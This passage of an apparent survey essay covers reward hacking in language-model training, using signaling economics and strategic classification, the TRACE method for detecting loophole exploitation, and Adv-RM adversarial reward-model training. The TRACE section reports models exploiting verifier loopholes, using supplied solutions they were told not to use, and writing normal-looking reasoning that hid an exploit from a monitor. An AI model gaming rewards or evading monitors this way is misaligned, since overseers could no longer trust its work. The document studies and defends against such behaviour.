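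Biologists have had a similar dispute about the handicap principle, the idea that animal signals such as the peacock's tail are honest because they are wasteful. Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó criticized the principle in 2020, arguing that honest signals need not be costly. Spence's numbers show how that is possible, since an honest sender never incurs the cost that deters a cheat.

Wasteful signaling can even leave everyone worse off. David Autor points out in his lecture notes on Spence's paper that the social value of information may be less than the cost of conveying it. If half the workers are in each group and the required level of education is 1.5, productive workers end up with 1.25 after the cost of signaling, and the others with 1. If nobody could signal and employers paid everyone the average productivity, all of them would get 1.5.

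A signal that works at one level of reward can fail at a higher one. If schooled workers earned 3 instead of 2, a less productive worker who schooled to the level of 1.5 would have 1.5 left, more than the basic wage. Employers would have to raise the requirement to somewhere between 2 and 4. Lowering $\beta$ in reward training has a similar effect on a policy, because the same reward then justifies a larger divergence.

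### The cost with the quality and without it

Spence compares productive workers with unproductive ones. The equivalent comparison for a policy is between its good and bad answers, since the same policy writes both.

Take the reference policy's answers to a prompt and sort them into good and bad. Let $a$ be the share of good answers that have the feature and $b$ the share of bad answers that have it. For a policy that otherwise writes like the good answers, always including the feature adds $-\log a$ to the divergence. For a policy that writes like the bad ones, it adds $-\log b$. The *cost asymmetry* is the difference:

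$$(-\log b) - (-\log a) = \log\frac{a}{b}$$

By Bayes' rule, learning that an answer has the feature multiplies the odds that the answer is good by the same ratio, $a/b$. If the feature is equally likely with and without the quality, seeing it is no evidence of quality.

This suggests that claim B should instead be that a feature is suspect when producing it takes about the same divergence with or without the quality it stands for. The table shows the four possible cases, with invented numbers for the divergence.

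| Feature | Share of good answers | Share of bad answers | Cost with the quality | Cost without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 60% | 55% | 0.51 | 0.60 | Suspect |
| A check showing that the solution fits the equation | 80% | 2% | 0.22 | 3.91 | Evidence of quality |
| An answer in rhyme that nobody asked for | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.91 | 6.91 | Suspect, though expensive |
| A flat yes or no to an unsettled question | 2% | 60% | 3.91 | 0.51 | Evidence against quality |

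Under Claim B, the confident tone would count as spurious and the rhyme would not, though neither is much evidence of quality. The check might also count as spurious, because most good answers already include it and a policy could easily add it to the rest.

The ratio $a/b$ also limits how much a policy can improve by being rewarded for the feature alone. If training reweighted answers exactly as the formula in the previous section describes, the odds of a good answer would move towards $a/b$ times their starting value as optimization pressure rose, and never go beyond it. If good and bad answers were equally likely at the start, rewarding the check could raise the share of good answers to at most 98%, and rewarding a confident tone could raise it to at most 52%. Rewarding flat answers to unsettled questions would push the share down towards 3%.

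Real training can do much worse than this. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, correct answers almost disappeared during training, and costs measured on the reference policy did not predict the drop.

The corrected criterion also applies only to features that serve as proxies for something else. Readers may value a clear layout for its own sake, so it can be a genuine feature even if it is as easy to produce in a bad answer as in a good one.

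### Agents who are better at gaming

Spence's result depends on more productive workers finding schooling easier. But people also differ in how good they are at gaming a test, and this ability may have little to do with the quality the test is meant to measure. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this, as described in the literature review of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). When some people can manipulate more easily than others and observers cannot see who they are, an action no longer reveals a person's type cleanly, so the market has less information.

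In Spence's example, enough such people would make school not worthwhile for productive workers. Suppose half the workers are productive, the required level is still 1.5, and some of the less productive workers are good at exams and also pay only $y/2$. Employers now pay schooled workers their average productivity. If a fifth of the less productive workers are good at exams, that average is 1.83, and the productive workers still go to school. If more than a third are, the average falls below 1.75, so a productive worker who pays 0.75 for school is left with less than the 1 they would earn without it.

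Language models can differ in the same way. Suppose one model writes hesitantly when it is wrong, while another is equally fluent whether right or wrong. A reward model trained on comparisons of the first model's answers could learn a large weight for fluency and then overrate the second model's mistakes. So how much harder a feature is to produce in wrong answers than in right ones has to be measured for the policy that will be trained.

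### Cutting the reasoning short

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use this text to estimate effort in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. They assume that a model exploits a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the task, so a model that hacks should be able to earn its reward after less reasoning than one that solves the task. The length of the text is a poor measure of effort, since a model can copy an answer and still write a long, plausible derivation.

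Their method, TRACE, cuts off a finished chain of thought at various points and inserts markers that end the reasoning and force the model to answer. On mathematics problems, they sample five answers at each cut and record the fraction that earn the proxy reward. On programming problems, they take one answer and record the fraction of tests it passes, or 1 if it uses the loophole. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this reward plotted against the fraction of the reasoning kept. A model that can earn the reward after a tenth of its reasoning scores about 0.9, while one that needs nearly all of it scores close to 0. They count an answer as a hack if its score is above the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

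Wang and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into the training tasks. In some mathematics runs, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In others, the verifier accepted any negative number. In some programming runs, the prompt contained a correct solution and an instruction not to use it. In others, the verifier accepted any program that contained the word "else". The researchers then identified the real hacks by replacing the hint with a wrong one, or by checking the answer with a verifier that had no loophole.

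TRACE was compared with a monitor, a larger model that read each full chain of thought and judged whether the answer was a hack. The monitor had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming. Both methods received an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Wang and colleagues report that TRACE improved on the monitors by more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in programming. In one test, where all the answers came from a single 3-billion-parameter model trained on data with hints, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics against about 0.7 for the monitor, and 0.6 in programming against less than 0.1. When only some of the mathematics training data contained a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8 once hacking had begun.

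Reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal that it is exploiting a loophole. In the case of the negative-number loophole, one model solved the problem in the usual way and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Its reasoning looked normal, so the monitor had little evidence of the exploit. But when the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model gave negative answers from the beginning.

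The experiments also show that different measures of cost can disagree. Divergence from the reference policy rose similarly during training in the hacking model and in an honest model trained without loopholes. Reasoning length did not distinguish the two models either, but the TRACE score did.

A model can learn an exploit that is not cheap in absolute terms. In a further experiment, the model had to work out the hint from a small calculation, such as $3\times3+3$ for 12. It learned the exploit more slowly when the hint took more steps, but its reward eventually got close to 1 with every version. The harder hints were also easier for a monitor to detect, because the model had to write out the calculation.

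A model that can answer a question immediately or guess it from the options will earn the reward early, and so get a high score, without cheating. Wang and colleagues found that models relied less on their written reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions and on logic puzzles with a fixed set of possible answers, though they suspect that some of this was guessing. A model that keeps writing after it has found the right answer will also get a high score. Comparing scores on clean questions before and after training might correct for this, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

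The threshold also causes problems. A model that has become better at mathematics may need less reasoning than it did at the start, so real progress could look like hacking. In the one set of GRPO runs that Wang and colleagues report, the honest model's score fell during training, which is reassuring for that setting. If the starting model already used hints, the threshold would be too high and the method would miss hacks. The method also cannot score an answer with no reasoning, such as those a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced when it learned to write "else".

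The researchers also used TRACE scores to find a loophole. They split the responses into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group and asked a language model to explain the difference. It correctly identified the answers disguised as problem numbers. But its prompt had already mentioned that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody has thought of.

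### Paying people to change how they use their phones

TRACE estimates how much effort one answer took. Björkegren and colleagues estimated the cost of changing particular features and used those costs to set the weights in a scoring rule. They ran a field experiment in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who can borrow and borrowers have learned which behaviour raises their credit limit.

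The researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones but not the content of calls or messages. A survey collected each person's income and other characteristics, which the scoring rules were meant to predict from phone use. In some weeks, participants received no incentive to change their behaviour, as a baseline. In other weeks, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants to do more of one thing, for example by offering 3 Kenyan shillings for each text they sent, up to a limit of 250.

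The model assumes that the cost of changing behaviour grows with the square of the change. If a rule gives weights $w$ to a list of behaviours and $C_i$ is person $i$'s matrix of costs, that person's best change in behaviour is

$$\Delta_i = C_i^{-1} w$$

This has the same form as the drift of a policy in the Gaussian case, where $\beta S^{-1}$ takes the place of $C_i$. The researchers measured $C_i$ by paying people, whereas $\beta S^{-1}$ depends on how much the policy's answers already vary.

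Texting was very easy to change. Each US cent offered per text raised the number of texts by about 24.5 a week, while each cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called in those hours by only 0.5. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple ones, such as the average length. People who said they had good technical skills found manipulation about 10% easier, and a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as a person at the 10th.

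The researchers then built two rules for predicting income. The standard rule fitted the baseline data. The adjusted rule minimized the prediction error that would remain after everyone had responded to the rule:

$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\; \sum_i \Big[\,y_i - w_0 - w^\top\big(x_i + C_i^{-1}w\big)\Big]^2$$

Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s true income score and $x_i$ is their behaviour without incentives. Both versions also penalized large weights and used at most three behaviours. The table gives the weights in cents per action and the costs in cents per action squared.

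| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Standard weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The standard rule rewards people for sending fewer texts. Dividing its weight on texts by the cost of changing them gives a predicted drop of about 11 texts for a typical person, compared with about 3 under the adjusted rule. The adjusted rule keeps nearly all of the standard rule's weight on calls, which cost about 17 times as much to change as texts.

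When participants could see the rule, the adjusted rule predicted better than the standard one. Its typical error for income was \$3.66, against \$3.87 for the standard rule. Across three targets (income, performance on an intelligence test and overall phone activity), the adjusted rule's error was \$4.31, 13% lower than the standard rule's \$4.93. Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The published adjusted rule's error was about 8% higher than the standard rule's error when kept secret.

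These results deserve some caution because phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income, and the comparison of published income rules uses 91 person-weeks for one rule and 74 for the other. Participants' responses to the published rule were too noisy to measure reliably. The adjusted rule also did slightly better across the three targets when participants could not see it, \$3.80 against \$4.00, and Björkegren and colleagues suggest this may be due to its smaller weights.

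They also simulated a decision-maker who keeps refitting the standard rule to people's latest behaviour, as companies often do. The rule's squared error was 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. Refitting on all the accumulated data took about a thousand rounds to bring the error down to 1.96, and refitting on only the latest round made the rule swing back and forth without settling. The adjusted rule reached 1.94 immediately. Its error was 10.8 when costs were set at twice their true value and the links between behaviours were ignored, so its accuracy depends on how well the costs are known.

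Field experiments of this kind are expensive. The researchers also asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their guesses were too low, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. Informed guesses may therefore be good enough to rank the features of a language model's answers by how easy they are to inflate, though the researchers did not test this.

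### When the easiest change is an improvement

The Kenyan experiment measured how hard it was to change each behaviour, but not whether changing it made anyone richer. Björkegren and colleagues explicitly leave out behaviours that affect the outcome, such as studying for an exam. Their method lowers the weight on behaviours that are easy to change, which is reasonable if all change is manipulation but harmful if some of it is improvement.

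Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formalize that distinction. A person who responds to a scoring rule is *gaming* if the response changes the score but not the quality that the score predicts, and *improving* if it raises the quality as well. They give the example of an employer who looks for contributions to open-source software. If skilled programmers contribute more, a rise in contributions is gaming when contributing teaches nothing and improvement when it also makes people better programmers.

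One might expect a score that ignores the causes of quality to encourage only gaming, but this depends on costs. In an example from the paper, a feature $X$ raises quality $Y$, and $Y$ in turn raises another feature $Z$. The score depends only on $Z$, and changing $Z$ directly does nothing for quality. People pay a cost of $\tfrac12 a^\top C a$ for a change $a$ in the two features, where the determinant of $C$ is 1. If the score is simply $Z$, their best response is

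$$a = C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-C_{12}\\ C_{11}\end{pmatrix}$$

Quality therefore changes by $-C_{12}$. If $C_{12}$ is zero, people change only $Z$, and the entire change is gaming. If $C_{12}$ is $-0.5$, changing both features together is cheaper than changing them separately, and quality rises by 0.5 even though the score doesn't use the feature that causes quality.

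The number of worked steps in an answer does not make it correct, but rewarding a policy for them could improve accuracy if the easiest way to write more steps is to reason more carefully. If the policy can just as easily split one step into three, the reward will not improve accuracy. The effect depends on what else changes when the policy adds steps, not only on how easily it can add them overall.

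Some earlier work assumed a cost function under which an action is free if it doesn't raise a person's quality and otherwise costs more the more it raises it. Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who could build such functions from data could work out which variables cause which, given only a list of which ones are directly linked. In a simple linear example, one can tell which features cause quality, and in which direction, by checking whether raising or lowering each one has a cost under a single such function. Costs that separate gaming from improvement therefore already include the information that claim B was supposed to provide.

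### When writing became cheap

The effort needed to produce a feature can also change quickly. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written job applications before and after language models made them easy to produce. They used data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers send a short proposal with a price. Their sample covers about 61,000 programming jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

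They measured effort by the time between a worker's first opening a job post and sending the application. They had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job, using nine criteria such as whether the worker had clearly read the post. In a sample they checked, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. They removed credit for tailoring from proposals that workers had copied almost unchanged from earlier ones.

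Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a well-tailored proposal was evidence of a worker's effort. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications from the same worker. Among hired workers, those who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored than another had the same advantage as a bid about \$26 lower, on jobs with budgets of \$30 to \$250.

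These signals take very little time to produce. The average worker spent less than a minute and a half on an application, and more than three-quarters spent under two minutes. Employers were still right to consider tailoring, which would be spurious under Claim B, because workers who were likely to do the job well were also more willing to spend that time. Employers did not pay significantly more for general polish, such as clear English and a professional tone. Workers can polish a proposal once and send it to many employers, so polish is weak evidence of how much effort went into any particular application.

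In April 2023, the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that workers spent more time on were slightly less tailored. From March 2024, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth only about \$15 to employers, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job well. Effort still predicted this almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer judge it from the proposal.

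Proposals' scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell proposals apart but had less reason to care about the differences. This matters for any test that looks for features with little variation or a sudden rise, because a feature can keep varying after it stops carrying information.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a Spence-style signaling model to the earlier data and simulated a market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, but employers in the later data still gave them some weight. Time on a page is an imperfect measure of effort, and the researchers could not see whether workers used other writing tools.

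A policy in reward training changes how hard features are to produce, much as the writing tool does. The reward model learned its weights from answers whose writers found some features easier to produce when they knew the subject. On Stack Exchange, for instance, a long and specific answer may well have taken knowledge and effort. A language model can produce length and apparent specificity without either. Once it has learned to do so, measurements of difficulty made before training no longer apply.

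## Adversarial training with a second reward model as referee

Developers can train an *attacker policy* to find answers that the reward model overrates, then use those answers to correct the reward model. This avoids having to measure in advance how hard each feature is to produce. To train the attacker, developers need a way to tell when a high-scoring answer is bad. Adv-RM, introduced by Bukharin and colleagues in 2025, uses a second reward model for this.

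### The proposal from 2016

The idea goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which describes reward hacking as a one-sided contest in which the learning system tries anything that might raise its score while the reward function stays fixed. The paper suggests making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations that the system rates as high reward but a human labels as low. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. The paper adds that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the agent it checks.

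Its writers did not build such a system, and Bukharin and colleagues argue that relying on human annotators this way would be expensive and difficult.

The 2016 paper also suggests combining several reward functions, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest score, since all of them at once may be harder for a policy to exploit. It warns that some bad behaviour may still affect all of them. Adv-RM combines the two suggestions, and the warning also applies to it.

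### Why two reward models disagree

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far reward models trained on the same data agree. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, fine-tuning five separate times from each of five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For example, the largest summarization models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

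The agreement did not hold for answers selected by optimization. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Training a policy against one model further reduced the agreement between models, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. The preference data left the scores of unusual answers largely undetermined, and the policy adapted to the mistakes of the model that trained it.

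Strong disagreement is therefore a sign that an answer lies outside the data. Earlier methods used this disagreement to restrain the policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores of a group of reward models (an ensemble) into one reward: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for variance. Taking the lowest score prevents overestimation as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer, but a single large overestimate can still raise the average.

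Comparing scores across models requires a common scale. Because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences in score, two models can fit the data equally well even if one scores every answer to a prompt higher than the other. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Bukharin and colleagues instead rescaled each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

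### How Adv-RM trains the attacker

Adv-RM uses disagreement as something for the attacker to seek out. Let $R_1$ be the reward model under attack, called the target, and $R_2$ the second reward model. Bukharin and colleagues begin with an attacker that maximizes the standard deviation of the models' scores, provided that

$$R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the reference policy's answers to prompt $x$. With two models, the standard deviation is proportional to $|R_1 - R_2|$.

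This objective has a flaw. Both models might give an answer a high score and differ only on how high. To favour answers that are likely to be bad, Bukharin and colleagues replaced it with

$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

Suppose $T(x) = 0$. Answer A scores 4 with the target and 1 with the second model, and answer B scores 0.5 and −2. The original objective is the plain gap between the two scores, which is 3 for A and 2.5 for B, so the attacker prefers A, an answer that both models rate above average. With $\lambda = 10$, the objective is −6 for A and 20.5 for B. The large weight makes the attacker look mainly for answers that the second model scores very low, among those that the target still rates above average.

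The training reward builds in the threshold:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is large enough that any answer below the threshold gets a lower reward than any answer above it. Below the threshold, the attacker can increase its reward only by raising the target's score. Bukharin and colleagues started the attacker from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, trained it with RLOO, and collected the answers it wrote throughout training.

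This reward does not account for how hard an answer is to produce, since it has no penalty for diverging from the reference policy and does not depend on how much reasoning went into the answer. Adv-RM therefore applies Claim C, that a feature is spurious if it rises while true quality does not, with the second reward model in place of true quality.

### Turning attacks into training data

Many answers from the attacker's training run, especially early ones, are failures, so Bukharin and colleagues filter them. They compute $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ for answers from the reference policy and keep an attack only if its value is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for those answers. If the reference values followed a normal distribution, about one in 40 reference answers would pass this test. The attack must also clear the threshold $T(x)$.

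Each surviving attack becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The preferred half is the reference policy's answer to the same prompt, chosen from those the target scores above average to make a poor answer unlikely. The target ranks the attack higher, so training on the pair pushes it toward the opposite ranking. No person checks the label, and an attack counts as worse because the second model scored it low enough.

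Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then train a new attacker against that model and repeat the process. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. By then, the same kind of attacker, guided by the same kind of second model, could no longer find much to exploit, though a different attacker might.

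### How often people agreed that the attacks were bad

The first test used Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model from Nvidia, as a simulated gold reference. The researchers used it to relabel a public preference dataset, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. The two differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. An attack succeeded on the standard test if the target preferred the attacking answer in a pair and the gold model preferred the other. The strict test also required the target to score the attacking answer above the average reference answer, and the gold model to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average.

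Adv-RM made four attempts at each prompt and submitted the one with the largest weighted gap. On prompts from its training set, 99% of its attacks passed the standard test and 93% passed the strict one. On new prompts, all of its attacks passed both. Textfooler, an older method that replaces words with synonyms, passed the standard test on 19% of new prompts and never passed the strict test.

The attack depended on each part of the design. Success on the strict test fell from 93% to 73% without the filter, to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold. Without a threshold, the attacker can write answers that both models score badly. With equal weights, it finds answers on which the models disagree, but most of them are not bad enough for the strict test.

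Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three of the best reward models on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. For two of the targets, the second model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. When that model was the target, they used an in-house reward model instead. Four people annotated 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them, and could mark two answers as similar in quality. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged pairs for 128 prompts, and a preference counted only if it held whichever answer came first.

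The table gives the share of attacks that each judge confirmed. The comparison rows show a policy that simply trained against the target for three times the duration that gave the best results.

| Target | Source of the answers | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Skywork 27B | Long training | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
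| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Long training | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| Nemotron 340B | Long training | 18% | 23% | 19% |

The human figures have a standard error of around five points, so the difference between 83% and 79% means little, but the gap between 83% and 24% on the second target is much larger. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks that work on the reward models can also work on model judges. Llama 405B and the second target are both from the Llama family, so they could plausibly share a weakness, though the researchers did not test for one.

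The judges also disagreed about Textfooler's attacks on Skywork. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of them, people 20% and Llama 405B 2%. A developer who used only one model judge as the gold reference could conclude that synonym replacement is a serious threat or that it hardly works, depending on the judge.

People also judged about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models to be no worse than the answers they were paired with. If the same rate held in the training data, about a fifth of the new pairs would teach the reward model a wrong ranking.

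### Repetition, gibberish and missing punctuation

The attacker found a different weakness in each target. Nemotron 340B gave high scores to the unpunctuated answers mentioned earlier, and Llama-Nemotron gave high scores to the ones with nonsense in the middle. Skywork overrated answers that repeated the prompt. Attacks on Skywork transferred weakly to another model, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models.

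The lack of transfer between reward models is partly a consequence of the method. The attacker is rewarded for responses that one model scores high and another scores low, so it tends to find weaknesses the models don't share. The lack of transfer is therefore poor evidence that reward models have few weaknesses in common.

These failures are also unusual in ordinary reward training. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) concludes from earlier work that reward hacking mainly exploits superficial features of language that correlate with high reward, such as those that make an answer look thorough. An ordinary reference policy very rarely writes nonsense in the middle of an answer, so a policy that does so diverges greatly from it. Claim B would therefore not have flagged the nonsense, although any program could generate it with almost no computation.

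### Long training produced few clearly bad answers

Training the policy for longer directly tests Claim A, that whatever rises under optimization is spurious. In the simulated setting, the policy did best after 50 steps, and Bukharin and colleagues let it continue to 150. The longer-trained policy's answers passed the standard test for a successful attack on about 8% of prompts, and the strict test on 3% of training prompts and 1% of new ones. They report that many of its answers were high quality, with small quirks such as excessive formatting.

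The features that increased in this policy included the formatting, and perhaps many others, although the gold model only occasionally preferred the alternative answer. With the real reward models, people judged the long-trained policy's answers worse in about a fifth of the pairs. Optimization pressure uncovered some errors, but someone relying on it alone would have had to find them among answers that were mostly as good or better.

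The experiment does not test much stronger optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall a long way when they trained without a KL penalty, and 150 steps may be too few to show such a fall. The simulated gold model may also reward heavy formatting, as the proxy does, in which case the 8% figure is too low. The human ratings are less open to this objection, although 50 pairs per method is a small sample.

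### Disagreement tracked quality only among attacks

Bukharin and colleagues also measured whether disagreement between the two reward models predicted the gold score. Among ordinary answers from the reference policy, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost no help in predicting quality. Among the attacker's answers, it was −0.70, so answers with more disagreement tended to have lower gold scores. The target's scores were similar in the two sets, so they do not explain the change.

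They conclude that disagreement is useful for picking out extreme cases but would mostly add noise as a penalty on every answer during policy training. This is the reason for the filter at 1.96 standard deviations.

A simple decomposition helps to explain the two figures. Suppose each model's score is the sum of true quality $q$, an error $c$ that both models share, and an error $u$ of its own:

$$R_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad R_2 = q + c + u_2$$

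Then the plain gap is

$$R_1 - R_2 = u_1 - u_2$$

True quality cancels in the gap between $R_1$ and $R_2$, so there is no particular reason to expect the gap to track quality among ordinary answers. The attacker's answers differ because its training selected them for a high $R_1$ and a low $R_2$. When the two models disagree on those answers, it is usually because the target overrated a bad one.

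The weighted gap behaves differently:

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

With $\lambda = 10$, each point of true quality lowers the weighted gap by 9 points. Bukharin and colleagues use the same symbol for the plain and weighted gaps, and do not make clear which one they correlated with the gold score. The correlation they report is near zero, as one would expect from the plain gap. If they used the weighted gap, the result would suggest that the second model barely tracked quality among ordinary answers, which would be worrying in a referee.

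### When both models make the same mistake

The decomposition also shows that the referee cannot catch errors that both models share. The shared error $c$ always appears together with $q$, so the attacker treats it as if it were real quality. Suppose both models overrate padded answers by one point. With $\lambda = 10$, padding then lowers the attacker's objective by 9 points, and the attacker learns to avoid the feature that an ordinary policy would exploit. If both models instead underrate something useful by one point, including it raises the objective by 9 points, provided that the answer still clears the threshold. The method would then label useful answers as rejected. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, that their method can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly.

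Eisenstein and colleagues found real errors of this kind. They found that training policies against groups of five reward models reduced reward hacking, and did so more when the models came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some hacks survived in every group. Summaries became too short when the models rewarded factual accuracy and too long when they rewarded quality, and a dialogue assistant overused formulaic answer formats. Length and format are among the easiest features for a policy to change. The simulated version of Adv-RM is more exposed to such errors than groups of separately pretrained models, because its two reward models differed only in the order of their training data.

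Adding more models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for $J$ judges whose errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average score, and the expected disagreement among them, are

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

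The second formula assumes that the judges are equally generous in scoring a prompt as a whole. The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$, so any error the judges share disappears from the disagreement and remains in the average. For two judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and independent errors, each quantity is 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.05, which makes the judges look more reliable, but the error variance of their average rises to 0.95.

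In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimate that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another audit, they sampled 32 answers per problem from a very small language model on school mathematics and selected the answer with the highest average score from five judges. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the 120 test problems, but this method selected a correct one for only 10%. That was 2.8 percentage points better than a single judge on average, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so these figures may not carry over to stronger policies.

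Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error cannot be identified from the judges' scores, however many judges there are. Adding any quantity $h$ that varies between answers and averages zero to true quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error, leaves all the scores and the disagreement between judges unchanged. The same problem arose with the two worlds where the trained policies were identical but people valued length in only one. An outside measure of quality can resolve the ambiguity, but its own errors then matter. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families as possible measures, their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, an audit could reach different conclusions depending on which of the two it used.

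Policies do find errors that several judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined verdicts of several language models. The policy's accuracy on school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising. Training with a single evaluator produced much the same pattern.

Some tasks allow a referee that does not share a reward model's errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a model that writes plausible but wrong steps in a mathematical solution against one that learns to catch them, and automatic mathematical checks decide whether a step is wrong. Few such checks exist for advice or essays, so a second reward model has to serve as the referee, as in Adv-RM. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) instead looks for signs of exploitation in the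 reward model's internal representations.

### What the corrected reward models did for policies

Bukharin and colleagues trained new policies against the corrected reward models. In the simulated setting, these policies peaked at a slightly higher gold score than conventionally trained ones and declined much less afterwards. With real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting model for two to three times as many steps as in conventional training. It was also more stable than policies trained on the average reward of an ensemble or on that average minus a penalty for disagreement.

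The strongest competitor was RRM, a simpler method that adds pairs whose rejected answer comes from a different prompt. That answer is irrelevant by construction, so RRM needs no referee. Training with Adv-RM was still much more stable than with RRM, which suggests that a reward model learns more from bad answers chosen for their high scores than from random bad ones. All the judges of these policies were models, including Llama 405B, which had confirmed only 24% of the attacks on one target.

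Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, with the overall RewardBench score rising from 83.29 to 83.99. Scores rose by nearly three points on difficult chat questions and by over one on reasoning, but fell by about one on ordinary chat. A benchmark like this would not have shown most of the improvement in stability.

The process took three times as much computation as conventional training, 672 hours on Nvidia A100 processors instead of 224. Each round adds 192 hours to train an attacker and 32 to train a new reward model. The policies did best with about 1,000 added pairs and worse with more, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks. Training does little to push an attacker toward new weaknesses once it has found one it can exploit reliably.

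### Training on edits instead of a learned attacker

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, do without a second reward model. They study reward models together with models that score text for search engines, because all of them fail in the same way, by scoring a worse text above a better one. For reward models, they start from an answer marked as rejected in the preference data and edit it until it outscores the preferred answer. They use the original human preference to decide which answer is better, assuming that the edits do not turn the worse answer into the better one.

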